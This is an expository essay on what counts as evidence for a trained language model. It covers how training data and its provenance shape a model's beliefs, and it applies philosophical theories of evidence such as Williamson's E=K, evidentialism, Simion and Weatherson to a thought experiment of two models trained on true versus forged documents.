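# What counts as evidence for a learned AI system, and how the origin of its training data matters

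## How a learned system comes to hold beliefs, and what the question of evidence is

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. It can answer questions, translate, write code or hold a conversation by producing one fragment after another. Its answers contain a lot of information about the world, such as the date of a treaty or the boiling point of ethanol. The model learned this information from text that other people wrote, from scores that people or other programs gave to its answers, and from whatever its user gives it, rather than from programmers entering facts by hand. Nobody checked most of that text, and the people and programs that score the answers can be wrong. The question of evidence is which propositions such a system may use as grounds for taking one thing to be true and another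 false.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model has beliefs in the full sense. A weaker definition is enough to state the question of evidence. A system believes a proposition if it has an internal state that it uses across tasks as if the proposition were true. For example, a model might answer "Paris" when a user asks for the capital of France, and also correct a pupil who has written "Lyon". If it uses the same internal state for both answers, and for others like them, it believes in this sense that Paris is the capital.

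### How information reaches a model

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units linked by connections that each have a numerical strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that training runs in stages and that an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes in training.

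Pretraining comes first and gives the model its broad base of information. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) at each point in an enormous body of text, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, stresses that the resulting probabilities measure how likely one continuation is relative to another, not whether a claim is true. If many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that predicts their writing well has to give "Sydney" some probability where they would write it, whether or not the model also stores the fact that the capital is Canberra.

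How much information about a text's origin survives pretraining depends on what the developers keep. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account, because the Allen Institute for AI released the training data along with this family of models. The pretraining mix has 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from web pages. The team extracted the running text from each page and discarded the HTML, the markup that gives a page its layout. Filters cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and the team then removed exact copies and near-copies. From each group of near-copies it kept the one that the crawler had collected most recently, which may not be where the text first appeared. The team also discarded the number of copies, although it regards that number as a weak sign of quality.

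*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) points out that many raw corpora include web addresses, but language models still process all content as equivalent samples. In its example, training treats a joke about Tim Cook of Apple ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") the same way as a biography of him. The model still gets whatever signs of origin are in the text itself, such as a byline, the phrase "according to the ministry", or the style of a forum post. After training, the weights contain no record of which document a stored fact came from. Even for researchers who have the training data, finding where a model learned something "remains an open research question", according to *NanoKnow* (2026), a benchmark for studying what models have stored.

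Fine-tuning changes the same weights using a smaller, selected dataset, often questions paired with good answers. The dataset for the reasoning version of Olmo 3 had about 2.3 million examples. Other language models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated many of the answers. The team filtered out examples that mentioned other model developers, so an answer from DeepSeek R1 reaches the new model without its source being named.

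Developers also train on feedback. The model produces several answers, an evaluator scores or ranks them, and the algorithm makes answers like the better-rated ones more probable. The evaluator may be a person, another model, or a program that checks a mathematical result against an answer key or runs tests on code. The evaluator's report is the resulting rating, preference or reward, and it doesn't include the reasons for the judgment. A person may prefer an answer because she has verified it, or because it is fluent and agrees with her, and the weights shift in the same direction either way. A program's check is better grounded, but it can be no more reliable than the key or tests it uses. When Ettinger and colleagues sorted correct from incorrect solutions in one large set of programming examples, they used test cases that another model, GPT-4.1, had generated.

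Text in the prompt does not change the model's weights. The prompt is everything the model is given when it answers, including the question, earlier turns of the conversation, any document the user has pasted in, and the results of any web search. The model computes its answer from the prompt and its weights, and the prompt no longer has any influence once it is removed. Whoever assembles the prompt can preserve a document's source by writing the author and date beside it, though this label may be false.

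Researchers call what a model draws from its weights parametric knowledge, and what it draws from the prompt contextual knowledge. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) criticises studies that try to separate the two by supplying both at once and inferring from the answer which one the model used, because this confuses where an answer came from with how the model settled a conflict. To avoid this, it uses paired examples in which the model can draw on only one of the two.

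### Claims and reports

*The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, outlines a system that LawZero hopes to build. It distinguishes a claim, which has the form "X", from a report, which has the form "source S said X". Suppose the training text includes Isaac Newton's words "I have an apple". The claim is "Newton has an apple", and the report is "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666".

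The claim and the report of it can each be true without the other. If Newton was joking, the report is true but the claim is false. If he had an apple and never mentioned it, the claim is true but the report is false. A text whose content is mistaken can therefore still be the source of a true report. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. That is false, but it is true that he wrote it. A report can also be true or false when the words it reports make no claim. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the technical paper behind the same proposal, observe that "Hello!" is neither true nor false, while the statement that somebody said "Hello!" is one or the other. LawZero wants to rewrite training data so that most texts appear as reports of what someone said or wrote,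 a step it calls contextualization.

A report is safer than the claim inside it, but it can still be false. Somebody may have invented Newton's remark two centuries later. In that case, the true proposition is longer, for instance that a certain web page contained, on a certain date, the sentence "Newton said he had an apple." Scholars are used to such nesting. *The Scientist AI* opens with a saying it credits to Democritus by way of Dionysius of Alexandria and Eusebius, so a careful reader has three links to consider.

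Ordinary pretraining does not determine whether a model learns a claim itself or learns that people make it, because training rewards accurate prediction of the text. A model could predict sentences about Newton's apple by storing that Newton had an apple, that people write this about him, or some mixture of the two. The resulting weights might predict text equally well but lead to quite different answers to a direct question.

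### What evidence does

The difference matters because of what evidence is for. In *E = K, but what about R?*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson describes three general tasks for evidence: it rules out hypotheses that are inconsistent with it, the best hypothesis is the one that best explains it, and the probability of a hypothesis is conditional on it.

Newton's remark, taken as evidence, rules out the hypothesis that he was silent throughout 1666. We can also ask whether the best explanation of the remark is that he had an apple, that he was joking, or that he was quoting someone, and how probable it is that he had an apple, given that he said so.

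Williamson argues that only propositions can do this work, and only true ones. A sheet of paper is not inconsistent with anything; what conflicts with a hypothesis is some proposition about the paper. As for truth, false evidence would be inconsistent with some true hypotheses and would rule them out. If Newton had no apple, a system that counted "Newton has an apple" as evidence would reject the correct hypothesis that his house was empty of fruit. (Williamson's own theory, E=K, is that a subject's evidence is all and only what the subject knows.)

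He also complains that philosophers who treat "intuitions as evidence" leave it unclear whether the evidence is the intuited proposition or the proposition that someone intuits it. The phrase "the training data is evidence" has the same ambiguity, since the evidence could be the claims in the data or the fact that the data contains them.

Probability theory makes the gap between the two measurable. The probability of a hypothesis h conditional on evidence e is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of e. Bayes' rule follows from this definition, and its simplest form uses odds, the ratio of the probability that h is true to the probability that it is false:

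odds of h after e = odds of h before e × ( P(e | h) / P(e | not-h) )

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It compares how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false.

Suppose the probability that Newton has an apple is initially 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4. The evidence is a report that he said he has one. Assume he would say this with probability 0.3 if he had an apple and 0.03 if he did not. The likelihood ratio is then 10, the new odds are 10 to 4, and the posterior (the probability after the evidence) is 10/14, or about 0.71. Any proposition has probability 1 conditional on itself, so a system that took the claim itself as evidence would be certain that Newton had an apple, even though his remark supports a probability of only about 0.71.

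A second, equally reliable witness with no connection to Newton would multiply the odds by 10 again, bringing the posterior to about 0.96. Another web page containing Newton's remark would add nothing if it merely copied the first. Multiplying is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent given the hypothesis and also independent given its negation.

Williamson gives an example in which ignoring this leads to a badly wrong answer. Somebody picks a number at random from 1 to 100, and the hypothesis is that it is odd. A perfectly reliable device indicates that the number is either 50 or an odd number below 50, which makes the hypothesis 25/26 probable. A second indication, that the number is either 50 or an odd number above 50, would on its own give the same probability. Each indication has a likelihood ratio of 25, and carelessly multiplying the ratios gives odds of 625 to 1 that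 the number is odd. But together the two indications entail that the number is 50, which is even. Williamson is criticizing the habit of speaking about evidence as if it were weight on a scale, where adding a second load to the same side always increases the total.

### Provenance

The figures 0.3 and 0.03 reflect assumptions about who was speaking, and would be different for a different speaker. Provenance is where a piece of training data came from: its author, date and venue, how someone made it and what others have done to it since. Some of this information is not in the document itself. Provenance is usually recorded as metadata, which *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) defines as high-level information, such as source and style, "that is not directly observable from the documents themselves".

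Extending the calculation shows how much losing the speaker's name can change the posterior. Suppose a habitual joker would say Newton had an apple with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.15 if it were not. His remark has a likelihood ratio of 2 and gives a posterior of one third, compared with 0.71 for the careful speaker. If the name is missing and the speaker is equally likely to be either man, the probability of the remark when there is no apple is 0.09, the average of 0.03 and 0.15, and the posterior is about 0.45. That is the right answer for someone who has lost the name, but it is too low if the careful man spoke and too high if the joker did.

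Provenance raises two questions that are easily confused. The first question is whether a belief's origin makes it reliable, which depends on how the system acquired the belief. A model that learned the boiling point of ethanol from chemistry textbooks has a belief with a good origin, even if the developers stripped every title and address from the text. The second question is whether the system can tell what the origin was. A model with a correctly labelled satirical article in its prompt can tell where the content came from, even though the source is unreliable.

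Some experimental evidence bears on the second question in its simplest case. In *Context or Knowledge* (2026), researchers had a model answer a question with a document in context, then asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its stored knowledge. The model might reread the document, judge whether the answer fits what it has stored, or use a trace left in its cache, which holds intermediate results from processing the conversation. When the researchers altered the cached values for the question and the answer, the model's account of its source changed, and this held across different facts. So at least part of that account seems to depend on a trace of how the answer arose. The trace distinguishes the prompt from the weights as a source, but it doesn't help identify which of several billion training documents put a fact into the weights.

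Humans are not always better placed. Williamson describes a zoo visitor who sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. The visitor takes "I saw a zebra" to be part of his evidence. It is not part of his evidence, because it is false, but he is in no position to find that out. Williamson concludes that a thinker often cannot tell what his own evidence includes, and he argues that rival theories have the same problem.

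When a learned system is trained on a page where Newton says he has an apple, the first question is what its evidence is: that Newton has an apple, that he said so, or only that the page contained those words. The second question is whether belief based on that evidence is rational. A rational system can still hold false beliefs, because true evidence can mislead, as when fingerprints and witnesses point to a woman whom someone has skilfully framed. The third question is whether the good origin of its training data is enough to entitle a system to a belief, or whether the system must also be able to tell that the origin was good.

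## Philosophical theories of evidence, applied to a trained model

Suppose developers in two possible worlds each train a language model on the same text, in the same order and with the same settings. The weights are identical. The text includes newspaper stories, an engineer's letters and the minutes of an inquest, all of which say that a railway bridge at Alden collapsed in 1911. In one world it did collapse, and the people who wrote the documents had seen the wreckage. In the other world the bridge never fell, and a forger wrote all the documents. The rest of the text is equally accurate in both worlds. When a user asks for the year of the collapse, both models answer "1911", and both use the same internal state to answer related questions. The informed model is the one trained on the true documents, and the deceived model is the one trained on the forgeries.

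Philosophers disagree about whether subjects in this position have the same evidence. They developed their theories for people and other animals, so the verdicts on the two models below extend those theories to a case the original works do not discuss. The verdicts also depend on the assumption that a model can know something, which is itself disputed.

### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson starts his argument for E=K, the thesis that a subject's evidence is what the subject knows, from the claim that only true propositions can be evidence. But most truths are of no use to a given subject. For example, the exact number of stones in the riverbed at Alden can't support anyone's conclusions if nobody has counted them. Evidence must therefore consist of truths the subject has access to, and Williamson takes the obvious form of access to be knowledge. On this view, you can't use a proposition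 as evidence if you don't know it, although you may think you can.

In *Knowledge and its Limits* (2000), where he proposed that evidence is knowledge (E=K), Williamson argues that a true belief held for good reasons is not enough. Suppose you watch a film of someone drawing balls from a bag and replacing each before drawing the next. Every ball so far has been red, and you infer that the next one, which you have not yet seen, was red too. Your belief is true and your reasons are good, but you do not know that the ball was red. Your evidence rules out the hypothesis that the first ball was black, but not the hypothesis that the unseen ball was black. So your belief about the unseen ball is not part of your evidence, and the natural explanation is that you do not know it. If it did count as evidence, it could support a belief about the following ball, which would become evidence in turn, until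 a few observations supported conclusions about a very long series of draws.

This idea about access supports the claim that only knowledge is evidence. The converse, that all knowledge is evidence, follows from the same idea, because you can reason with any truth you know. One might restrict evidence to a basic kind of knowledge, such as what we perceive or introspect. Williamson replies that the publicly available evidence for the Holocaust consists of many kinds of historical facts, and that no such restriction fits the way we use them. Restricting evidence to perception would suit a language model even less, since it has never seen the things it writes about.

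E=K also defines evidential probability. If K is the conjunction of everything the subject knows, the probability of a hypothesis h on the subject's evidence is P(h | K), where P measures how plausible hypotheses are before any evidence. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, calls this the sort of probability most relevant to the epistemology of science. Whatever the subject knows has probability 1. K is always consistent, because whatever is known is true and truths can't contradict one another. The claims in a training corpus often do contradict one another, so a probability conditional on all of them would be undefined.

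Under E=K, the two models can have very different evidence about the bridge. Suppose that, before any evidence about Alden, the probability of a collapse in 1911 is 0.01. Documents like these would appear in the training text with probability 0.5 if the bridge had collapsed then, and 0.0005 if it had not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,000, and the documents raise the probability of a collapse to about 0.91. If the informed model knows that the bridge collapsed in 1911, the probability on its evidence is 1. The deceived model cannot know this, because in its case the claim is false. If it knows that its training text contained such documents, the probability on its evidence is about 0.91. If it stored only the claim, the probability may still be 0.01, even though it gives the same answer as the informed model, "1911".

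LawZero's contextualization would give both models some true propositions to rely on. The reports would have to be worded cautiously, because "The *Alden Courier* reported the collapse" is false if the forger invented the newspaper.

### Evidence as inner states

Evidentialism is the view that whether a belief is justified depends on the believer's evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its best-known defenders, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that this evidence consists only of the believer's current mental states. *Evidentialism and the Problem of Basic Competence* attributes to them a related view of perception, on which experiences serve as premises. For example, the experience of seeming to see a bridge in ruins is evidence for the belief that it is in ruins. The same work contrasts this with Williamson's view, on which perceptual knowledge rests on experience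 but experience is not evidence for it.

The two models have identical weights, so they go through identical internal states when given the same prompt. They therefore have the same evidence if any of those states are mental, and none otherwise. On a strict reading of "current", the stored fact about the bridge would not be evidence until a prompt brought it into use.

It is also unclear what in a model would count as something seeming true to it. A high probability for the next word "1911" is not enough, because a model continuing a novel also gives high probabilities to words that report invented events. A belief, in the weak sense that applies to models, is a better candidate. Even then, the evidence would be a proposition about that belief state, such as "it seems to me that the bridge collapsed", and a model might never represent a proposition of that form.

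Williamson objects more generally to theories of this type. A sufficiently consistent and blinkered Holocaust denier may do very well by the standard of his own internal states, yet he lacks evidence for his claim. The same is true of a model trained only on denialist writing. A defender of Conee and Feldman could reply that this model does have evidence, but that it is misleading. The reply is coherent, but it makes historical archives irrelevant to what the model's evidence supports until their contents affect its internal states.

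### Evidence as facts that indicate knowledge

Mona Simion, in *Evidence as Knowledge Indicators*, agrees with Williamson that evidence consists of facts, whether about the world or about the subject's own psychology, but she doesn't require the subject to know them already. On her account, a fact e is evidence for a proposition p, for a subject S, if and only if S is in a position to know e and P(p | e) > P(p), where P is the probability on S's total evidence.

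Someone is in a position to know a fact, roughly, when it is within easy reach of a capacity whose function is to generate knowledge. The fact must be of a kind that this type of creature can process. Your car in the driveway is evidence for Simion that you are at home, but not for her three-year-old son, who can't make the connection. The creature must also not have too much to take in at once, and the surroundings must make the fact easy to find. We should read the newspaper on the table, but we needn't look for a letter under the doormat. For a model, a document in the prompt would normally be within easy reach, unless the prompt was too long for the model to process properly. A training document that left no trace in the weights would be out of reach.

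Simion holds that a brain recently placed in a vat, with electrodes feeding it the experience of a tree, has evidence that there is a tree in front of it, because the experience is a fact it is in a position to know. By the same reasoning, the deceived model could have evidence for the collapse if it is in a position to know some fact that makes the collapse more probable, such as the fact that its training left it with a stored state representing the collapse as having happened. The informed model could have both this fact and the collapse itself as evidence, so the two models' evidence would partly overlap.

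She treats a brain that has been in a vat from birth differently. Its thoughts never had any connection with Earth's trees, so in her view it has no beliefs about them, though any beliefs it has about things in the vat may be justified. If a forger had written the whole training corpus, not just the papers about Alden, the deceived model might similarly have no beliefs about bridges, and so no false ones.

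Her account raises a difficulty for models that does not arise in the vat case. She holds that cognitive capacities get their functions from their history, as lungs get the function of taking up oxygen from theirs. Pretraining selects weights for predicting text, which is different from generating knowledge. A model that has only been pretrained might therefore lack a capacity whose function is to generate knowledge. Further training that rewards correct answers, checked against the facts, would give a better reason to think the model has one.

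Simion's main argument against E=K concerns people who ignore evidence available to them. A detective learns that John is a butler and that he is a very nice man with an impeccable record. Someone also tells him that the only butler who fits this description was seen stabbing the victim. Wishful thinking keeps him from believing the last part, so he doesn't know it, and under E=K it is not part of his evidence. E=K then implies that he is justified in thinking John innocent, which Simion finds plainly wrong. Similarly, if a model disregarded a document in its prompt because the document conflicted with its stored facts, E=K would imply that the document was not part of the model's evidence.

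Williamson had considered a theory close to Simion's and rejected it. His objection was that a person might be in a position to know any one of a hundred propositions but unable to attend to all of them together, and it seems wrong to credit her with evidence that she cannot take in as a whole. Simion's limit on quantity answers this objection. To explain what the detective did wrong, Williamson can appeal to a norm of being open to gaining evidence, which he applies to an employer who reads the CVs of his preferred race and gender carefully and skims the others. Every belief the employer forms may be knowledge, and his decision may fit his evidence, but he was not open enough to gaining evidence. If that norm also covers the detective, the two philosophers agree that he is at fault and disagree only about whether he already had the evidence he ignored.

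### Evidence that depends on interests

Weatherson (2024), in *Evidence*, argues that a subject can lose evidence merely because a new question has become important. Parveen notices her friend Rahul across a restaurant, in less than ideal conditions. Normally we would say that her evidence includes the fact that he is there. She then plays a game in which she picks one of two sentences, "Two plus two equals four" or "Rahul is in this restaurant," and wins $50 if she correctly says whether it is true. If her evidence still included Rahul's presence, a bet on it would be worth the full $50 and as sensible as a bet on arithmetic. Weatherson thinks that only the bet on arithmetic is rational, and concludes that Parveen loses this evidence when she plays the game.

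To work out which propositions remain, he imagines an ideal interpreter who attributes evidence to people in whatever way makes their choices rational. In simple cases this leads to a rule of averaging. Suppose a bet on p wins 1 unit or loses 100, and the rest of the evidence gives p a probability of 0.9. If p is evidence, the bet is worth 1. If p is not, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1. The average is −4.05, which is worse than declining the bet, so p is not part of the evidence. If the possible loss is only 15, the two values are 1 and −0.6. Their average is 0.2, so p is part of the evidence.

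Weatherson says that the facts in a reliable history book are evidence when we are thinking about history, but not when we are asking whether the book is reliable. The informed model could use the collapse as evidence when a user wants to date a photograph of the river, but not when a user wants to know whether the Alden papers are forgeries. The deceived model could use it for neither, because Weatherson keeps the half of E=K that says evidence must be known. To apply his theory to a model, we also need some idea of the model's interests. These might depend on the question in the prompt or on what is at stake for the user. A model often cannot tell whether a question about the bridge comes from someone doing a quiz or from an engineer planning to reopen the line, so it might not be able to tell what its evidence is.

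Weatherson identifies evidence with basic knowledge, which is knowledge that currently needs no further support. Knowledge can become basic when a person forgets its source. In one example, Jaidyn believes something because he read it in a reliable historian's book, but six months later he has forgotten where he read it. A friend then mistakenly tells him that the historian is unreliable. Jaidyn suspends judgement about the historian but keeps the belief, because he doesn't realise it came from the historian's book. Weatherson concludes that Jaidyn still knows what he read and that it is now part of his evidence, although he would have lost the knowledge if he had remembered the source.

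The informed model is in Jaidyn's position for nearly everything it learned in pretraining. If a prompt warns it that the Alden papers are unreliable, it may be unable to tell which of its stored facts came from them. Weatherson excuses Jaidyn because people are finite and have no duty to remember all their sources. This excuse is less convincing for a model whose developers had the web address of every page and chose to discard it. If knowledge can become basic only when forgetting its source is reasonable, then what the model has as evidence may depend on whether its developers had a good reason to remove the sources.

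### Whether the deceived model is irrational

The fact that neither model can tell which world it is in does not show that the two models have the same evidence. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, describes a row of rods in which nobody can see any difference in length between neighbours, although the first and last visibly differ. If being indistinguishable always meant being the same, all the rods would have the same length. This argument does not refute Conee and Feldman, who would say that the models have the same evidence because their inner states actually are the same.

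Thomas Kelly, in an objection to E=K that Williamson answers at length, is willing to give up the idea that deceived thinkers have the same evidence as undeceived ones. He finds it much harder to accept that the deceived are simply unreasonable, like people who believe things on a whim. In a further copy of the model, random damage to the weights could have produced the answer "1911". The deceived model seems to be doing better than this damaged one, yet E=K may leave both without any evidence for the collapse. Kelly also argues against the obvious reply that the deceived thinker at least knows how things appear. Someone who suspects nothing may never think about appearances, and a young child may be unable to.

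Williamson grants all of this but denies that reasonableness is always a matter of evidence. We can assess the evidence for a belief or the dispositions that produced it. Someone who forms beliefs in a way that normally yields knowledge has good dispositions, even if a demon deceives them. Conversely, bad dispositions can produce knowledge when circumstances are favourable, which Maria Lasonen-Aarnio calls "unreasonable knowledge".

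The two models have the same dispositions, so by this standard they are equally reasonable or equally unreasonable, depending on how the training process responds to text. If the process stores any claim that appears often enough, it does well only where most repeated claims are true. In that case the deceived model is unreasonable, and the informed model may have unreasonable knowledge. If the process gives more weight to independent documents that agree in their details, the deceived model is reasonable but mistaken, like a careful historian fooled by a very good forger.

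Philosophers also disagree about what to call a false belief that comes from good dispositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge-First Theories of Justification* explains that if justification means having enough evidence, and evidence is knowledge, then justification must also be understood in terms of knowledge. Williamson accepts that deceived people are not justified but says they have an excuse. His primary norm is to believe only what you know. The secondary norm is to be disposed to comply with the primary one, and the tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation. Believers who satisfy only the tertiary norm are excused.

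Williamson's argument relies on cases of intuitively unjustified belief that seem to satisfy the tertiary norm. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that these beliefs do not satisfy the norm when it is stated more carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that meeting it justifies a belief. *Justification, excuse, and dispositions to follow norms* (2026) defends an account of excuse in terms of dispositions to follow norms.

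Others do not return to an account based on inner states, but still allow that deceived thinkers can be justified. Simion says that a brain in a vat has justified beliefs as long as its capacities for generating knowledge are working properly. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* proposes a liberal externalism in which publicly known facts are evidence, but evidence is not limited to knowledge. On this view, even radically deceived thinkers often have justification.

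For ruling out hypotheses, the two models more plausibly have different evidence. Suppose each model finds in its prompt a timetable for 1912 that lists trains over the Alden bridge. The informed model can use the collapse to conclude that the timetable is wrong or that someone rebuilt the bridge quickly. If the deceived model does the same, it rejects a correct document because of a false one. The opposing intuition, that the two models are on a par, is well founded if it is about how they reason. The deceived model would be irrational only if its dispositions were at fault, and the forgery alone does not show that they are.

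### Whether uncertain inference can produce evidence

Jeffrey Dunn argued in 2014 that E=K is inconsistent with Bayesian updating. In his example, you wake up, learn that light is coming through the curtains (E), and infer that the sun has risen (A). A has probability 0.5 beforehand and 0.9 conditional on E. Bayesian updating, also called conditionalization, makes your new probability for A equal to its old probability conditional on E, so it should now be 0.9. But if the inference gives you knowledge of A, then E=K makes A part of your evidence, so its probability should be 1 instead.

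Williamson replies in *Knowledge-First Inferential Evidence* (2023) that inference takes time. Just after you notice the light, you know E but not A, and A has probability 0.9. A few seconds later you draw the conclusion and come to know A. Your evidence has grown, and the probability of A is now 1.

Dunn had anticipated a reply like this and found the second rise mysterious, because nothing new has come in from outside. Williamson answers that people often learn things without new input. You might see a woman who looks familiar and realise minutes after leaving that she was John's sister. In other cases the rise depends on circumstances that the earlier probability did not reflect. When white smoke comes from the Sistine Chapel, you learn that the cardinals have elected a Pope, even though smoke does not guarantee an election. If a Swiss Guard had lit the fire during the voting, and the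 cardinals had happened to elect a Pope anyway, your belief would have been true but would not have counted as knowledge.

The reply removes the contradiction, but it makes the result of the last step depend on the world, which is awkward in the case of the two models. The Alden documents support the collapse with probability 0.91, but in both worlds training goes further and stores the collapse as a plain fact. This step produces the same weights in both models, yet it yields knowledge in the informed model, raising the evidential probability to 1, and a mistake in the deceived model. A model that bet everything on its stored facts would therefore be betting in line with its evidence in the informed model's world, but far beyond its evidence in the deceived model's world.

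Training may also skip the stage in which the model knows about the documents but has not yet drawn the conclusion. Williamson allows that a subject can learn E and A simultaneously, but he doesn't discuss a subject that learns A without ever knowing E. A model would be such a subject if it stored the claim and nothing about the documents. Its knowledge of the claim would then have to come from the text in some way other than inference from known reports.

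Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues that conditionalization is too rigid when learning that E is true also changes our view of what makes E true. His alternative allows two pieces of evidence that are true in exactly the same possible worlds to support different updates if different things make them true.

### Inflation by small steps

Williamson used the chain reaction to argue that justified true belief is not enough for evidence. Zardini (2017), in *K ⊈ E*, uses essentially the same reasoning against Williamson's claim that all knowledge is evidence. He argues that, given a plausible principle about how we gain knowledge by uncertain inference, this claim lets evidence expand by small steps to an unacceptable extent.

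We can illustrate Weatherson's example about distances with pigeons. Suppose we have checked that all the pigeons within three miles of a town eat the same seeds. Diets change gradually from place to place, so we may infer that the pattern extends one more mile, but not two. If this inference gives us knowledge about the pigeons within four miles, that knowledge is evidence under E=K. We can then use the same rule to infer that the pattern extends to five miles, although we have not observed another pigeon.

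A defender of E=K could deny that the second inference yields knowledge. Weatherson's challenge is that the defender must then explain why someone who had observed the pigeons out to four miles could go on to infer the claim about five. One possible answer is that the observer learns much more than the general claim, including how many birds there were and where, so she has richer evidence than someone who inferred it. It is doubtful that this answers every version of the argument, since the general claim alone has probability 1 on both people's evidence. Weatherson proposes that inferred knowledge is not evidence while it still depends on the observations for support.

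Weatherson's solution works less well when models learn from one another. Suppose a model has learned which seeds the pigeons within three miles eat, and it correctly infers and writes that all pigeons within four miles eat the same seeds. Developers then train a second model on this sentence without marking it as an inference. Weatherson thinks that a person who reasonably forgets that a belief was partly inferred may use it as evidence for one further inference. If this applies to the second model, it may infer that the pattern extends to five miles and write that down for a third model to learn. Each model takes only one permissible step, but the chain can continue until the claims are false. Recording the sentence's source in the training data would prevent this, because the second model could then treat the sentence as an inference from observations within three miles.

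### False evidence and evidence for itself

Some philosophers think that false propositions can be evidence. Christopher Michael Cloos holds that for a proposition to be evidence, the people engaged in an inquiry must agree that it is relevant, which they can do even if it is false. Scientific measurements seem to support the idea, since a model that gives the boiling point of ethanol as 78 °C is slightly wrong but can still reason well from the figure. Williamson answers that the evidence in such cases is the true proposition that the boiling point is approximately 78 °C. This answer does not work for the bridge, because in the deceived model's world it is not even approximately true that the bridge collapsed. A theory that counted the collapse as evidence would have the model rule out the truth.

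E=K also implies that a known proposition is evidence for itself. Brown (2022), in *Replies to Fratantonio and Lasonen-Aarnio; Goldberg; Greco; Kelp, Carter and Simion; Littlejohn*, objects that it is odd to cite a proposition when someone asks for your evidence for it. For example, if a user asks the informed model how it knows that the bridge collapsed, "the bridge collapsed" is not a useful answer. Williamson regards this as a harmless limiting case. On the standard definition, e is evidence for h if it raises the probability of h, and any proposition with an initial probability below 1 raises its own probability to 1. Simion adds that most rival theories also count known propositions as evidence, so the objection applies to them too. Neither reply addresses the user's question about where the belief came from.

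### Not being able to tell what one's evidence is

Under E=K, neither model can tell from its internal states alone whether the collapse is part of its evidence. This looks like a serious defect, because we want evidence to guide us. Williamson claims that rival theories are no better off. He argues that if evidence consisted of the truths we introspect, we would often find it hard to say which truths those were, because inner life is fleeting and unclear.

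He adds that the problem comes from the difficulty of searching one's knowledge as well as from the risk of error. An animal with a great deal of perceptual knowledge may have no quick way to tell that it lacks a particular proposition. It would have to search everything it knows, perhaps stored in several formats, and would not know the answer until the search finished. A language model has a similar difficulty. Its weights may not represent the fact that it has never read about a certain village, and it may produce an answer about the village instead of recognising the gap.

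Fratantonio examines a version of the objection known as the access problem. We seem able to find out what our evidence is by reflection alone. If our evidence consists of known truths about the world, we could then learn about the world by reflection alone, which seems too easy. A defender of this view can restrict how much reflection reveals or revise the idea of what knowledge by reflection is. For the two models, the restriction seems unavoidable. Their reflections are identical, so any reflection that led one of them to believe correctly that the bridge collapsed would lead the other to believe it falsely.

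Inner-state theories do somewhat better here in principle, since a model could have access to its own states. In practice this is uncertain, because a model's description of its internal states may be inaccurate. Access to those states also would not help anyone decide whether to believe the model about the bridge. Under E=K, researchers could not tell which model had the collapse as evidence by examining the weights, however closely. They would need to know who wrote the documents or find out independently what happened at Alden.

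## Whether a learned system can know anything

If evidence is knowledge (E=K), a system that knows nothing has no evidence. The comparison of the two Alden models assumed that the informed model could know that the bridge collapsed in 1911. If it can't, then under E=K neither model has any evidence, whether its archives were honest or forged. Most philosophers agree that a person who knows something believes it, that it is true, and that she isn't right merely by luck. Nobody doubts that many of a model's answers are true, so the dispute is about whether the model believes them and whether it is right merely by luck.

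### Belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards that an internal state of a model should meet before we call it a belief. The paper focuses on internal states because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes work badly on models. Economists can learn what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read every number that a model computes while it processes a sentence. They can train a probe, a separate and much smaller model, to predict from some of those numbers whether the sentence is true. A successful probe may have found where the model represents truth, or it may have found something else that happens to correlate with truth in the test sentences.

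The accuracy standard requires the representation to be mostly right on subjects where we expect the model to be right. True beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong could not explain that. Azaria and Mitchell built probes using accuracy alone and got high scores, but their sentences included no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve.

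Coherence requires the representation to follow the rules of logic and probability, at least roughly. A model confident that Paris is in France should not also be confident that it isn't, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the model's confidence. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answer. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to one. However, properties other than truth are coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe could meet this standard by tracking which sentences most Westerners believe.

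Such a probe would not show whether the model had stored a claim or only that people make it. What people say about settled matters is almost always true, so to tell these apart, researchers would have to test widely repeated sentences that the model has had the chance to learn are false, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

Under the uniformity standard, a model should represent truth the same way for cities, numbers and medicine, so that a probe trained on one subject works on another. The evidence on this was mildly unfavourable in 2024. Marks and Tegmark had found that the pattern marking a true sentence about cities could differ between positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a matter of convenience, because better techniques might reveal a common pattern that simple probes miss.

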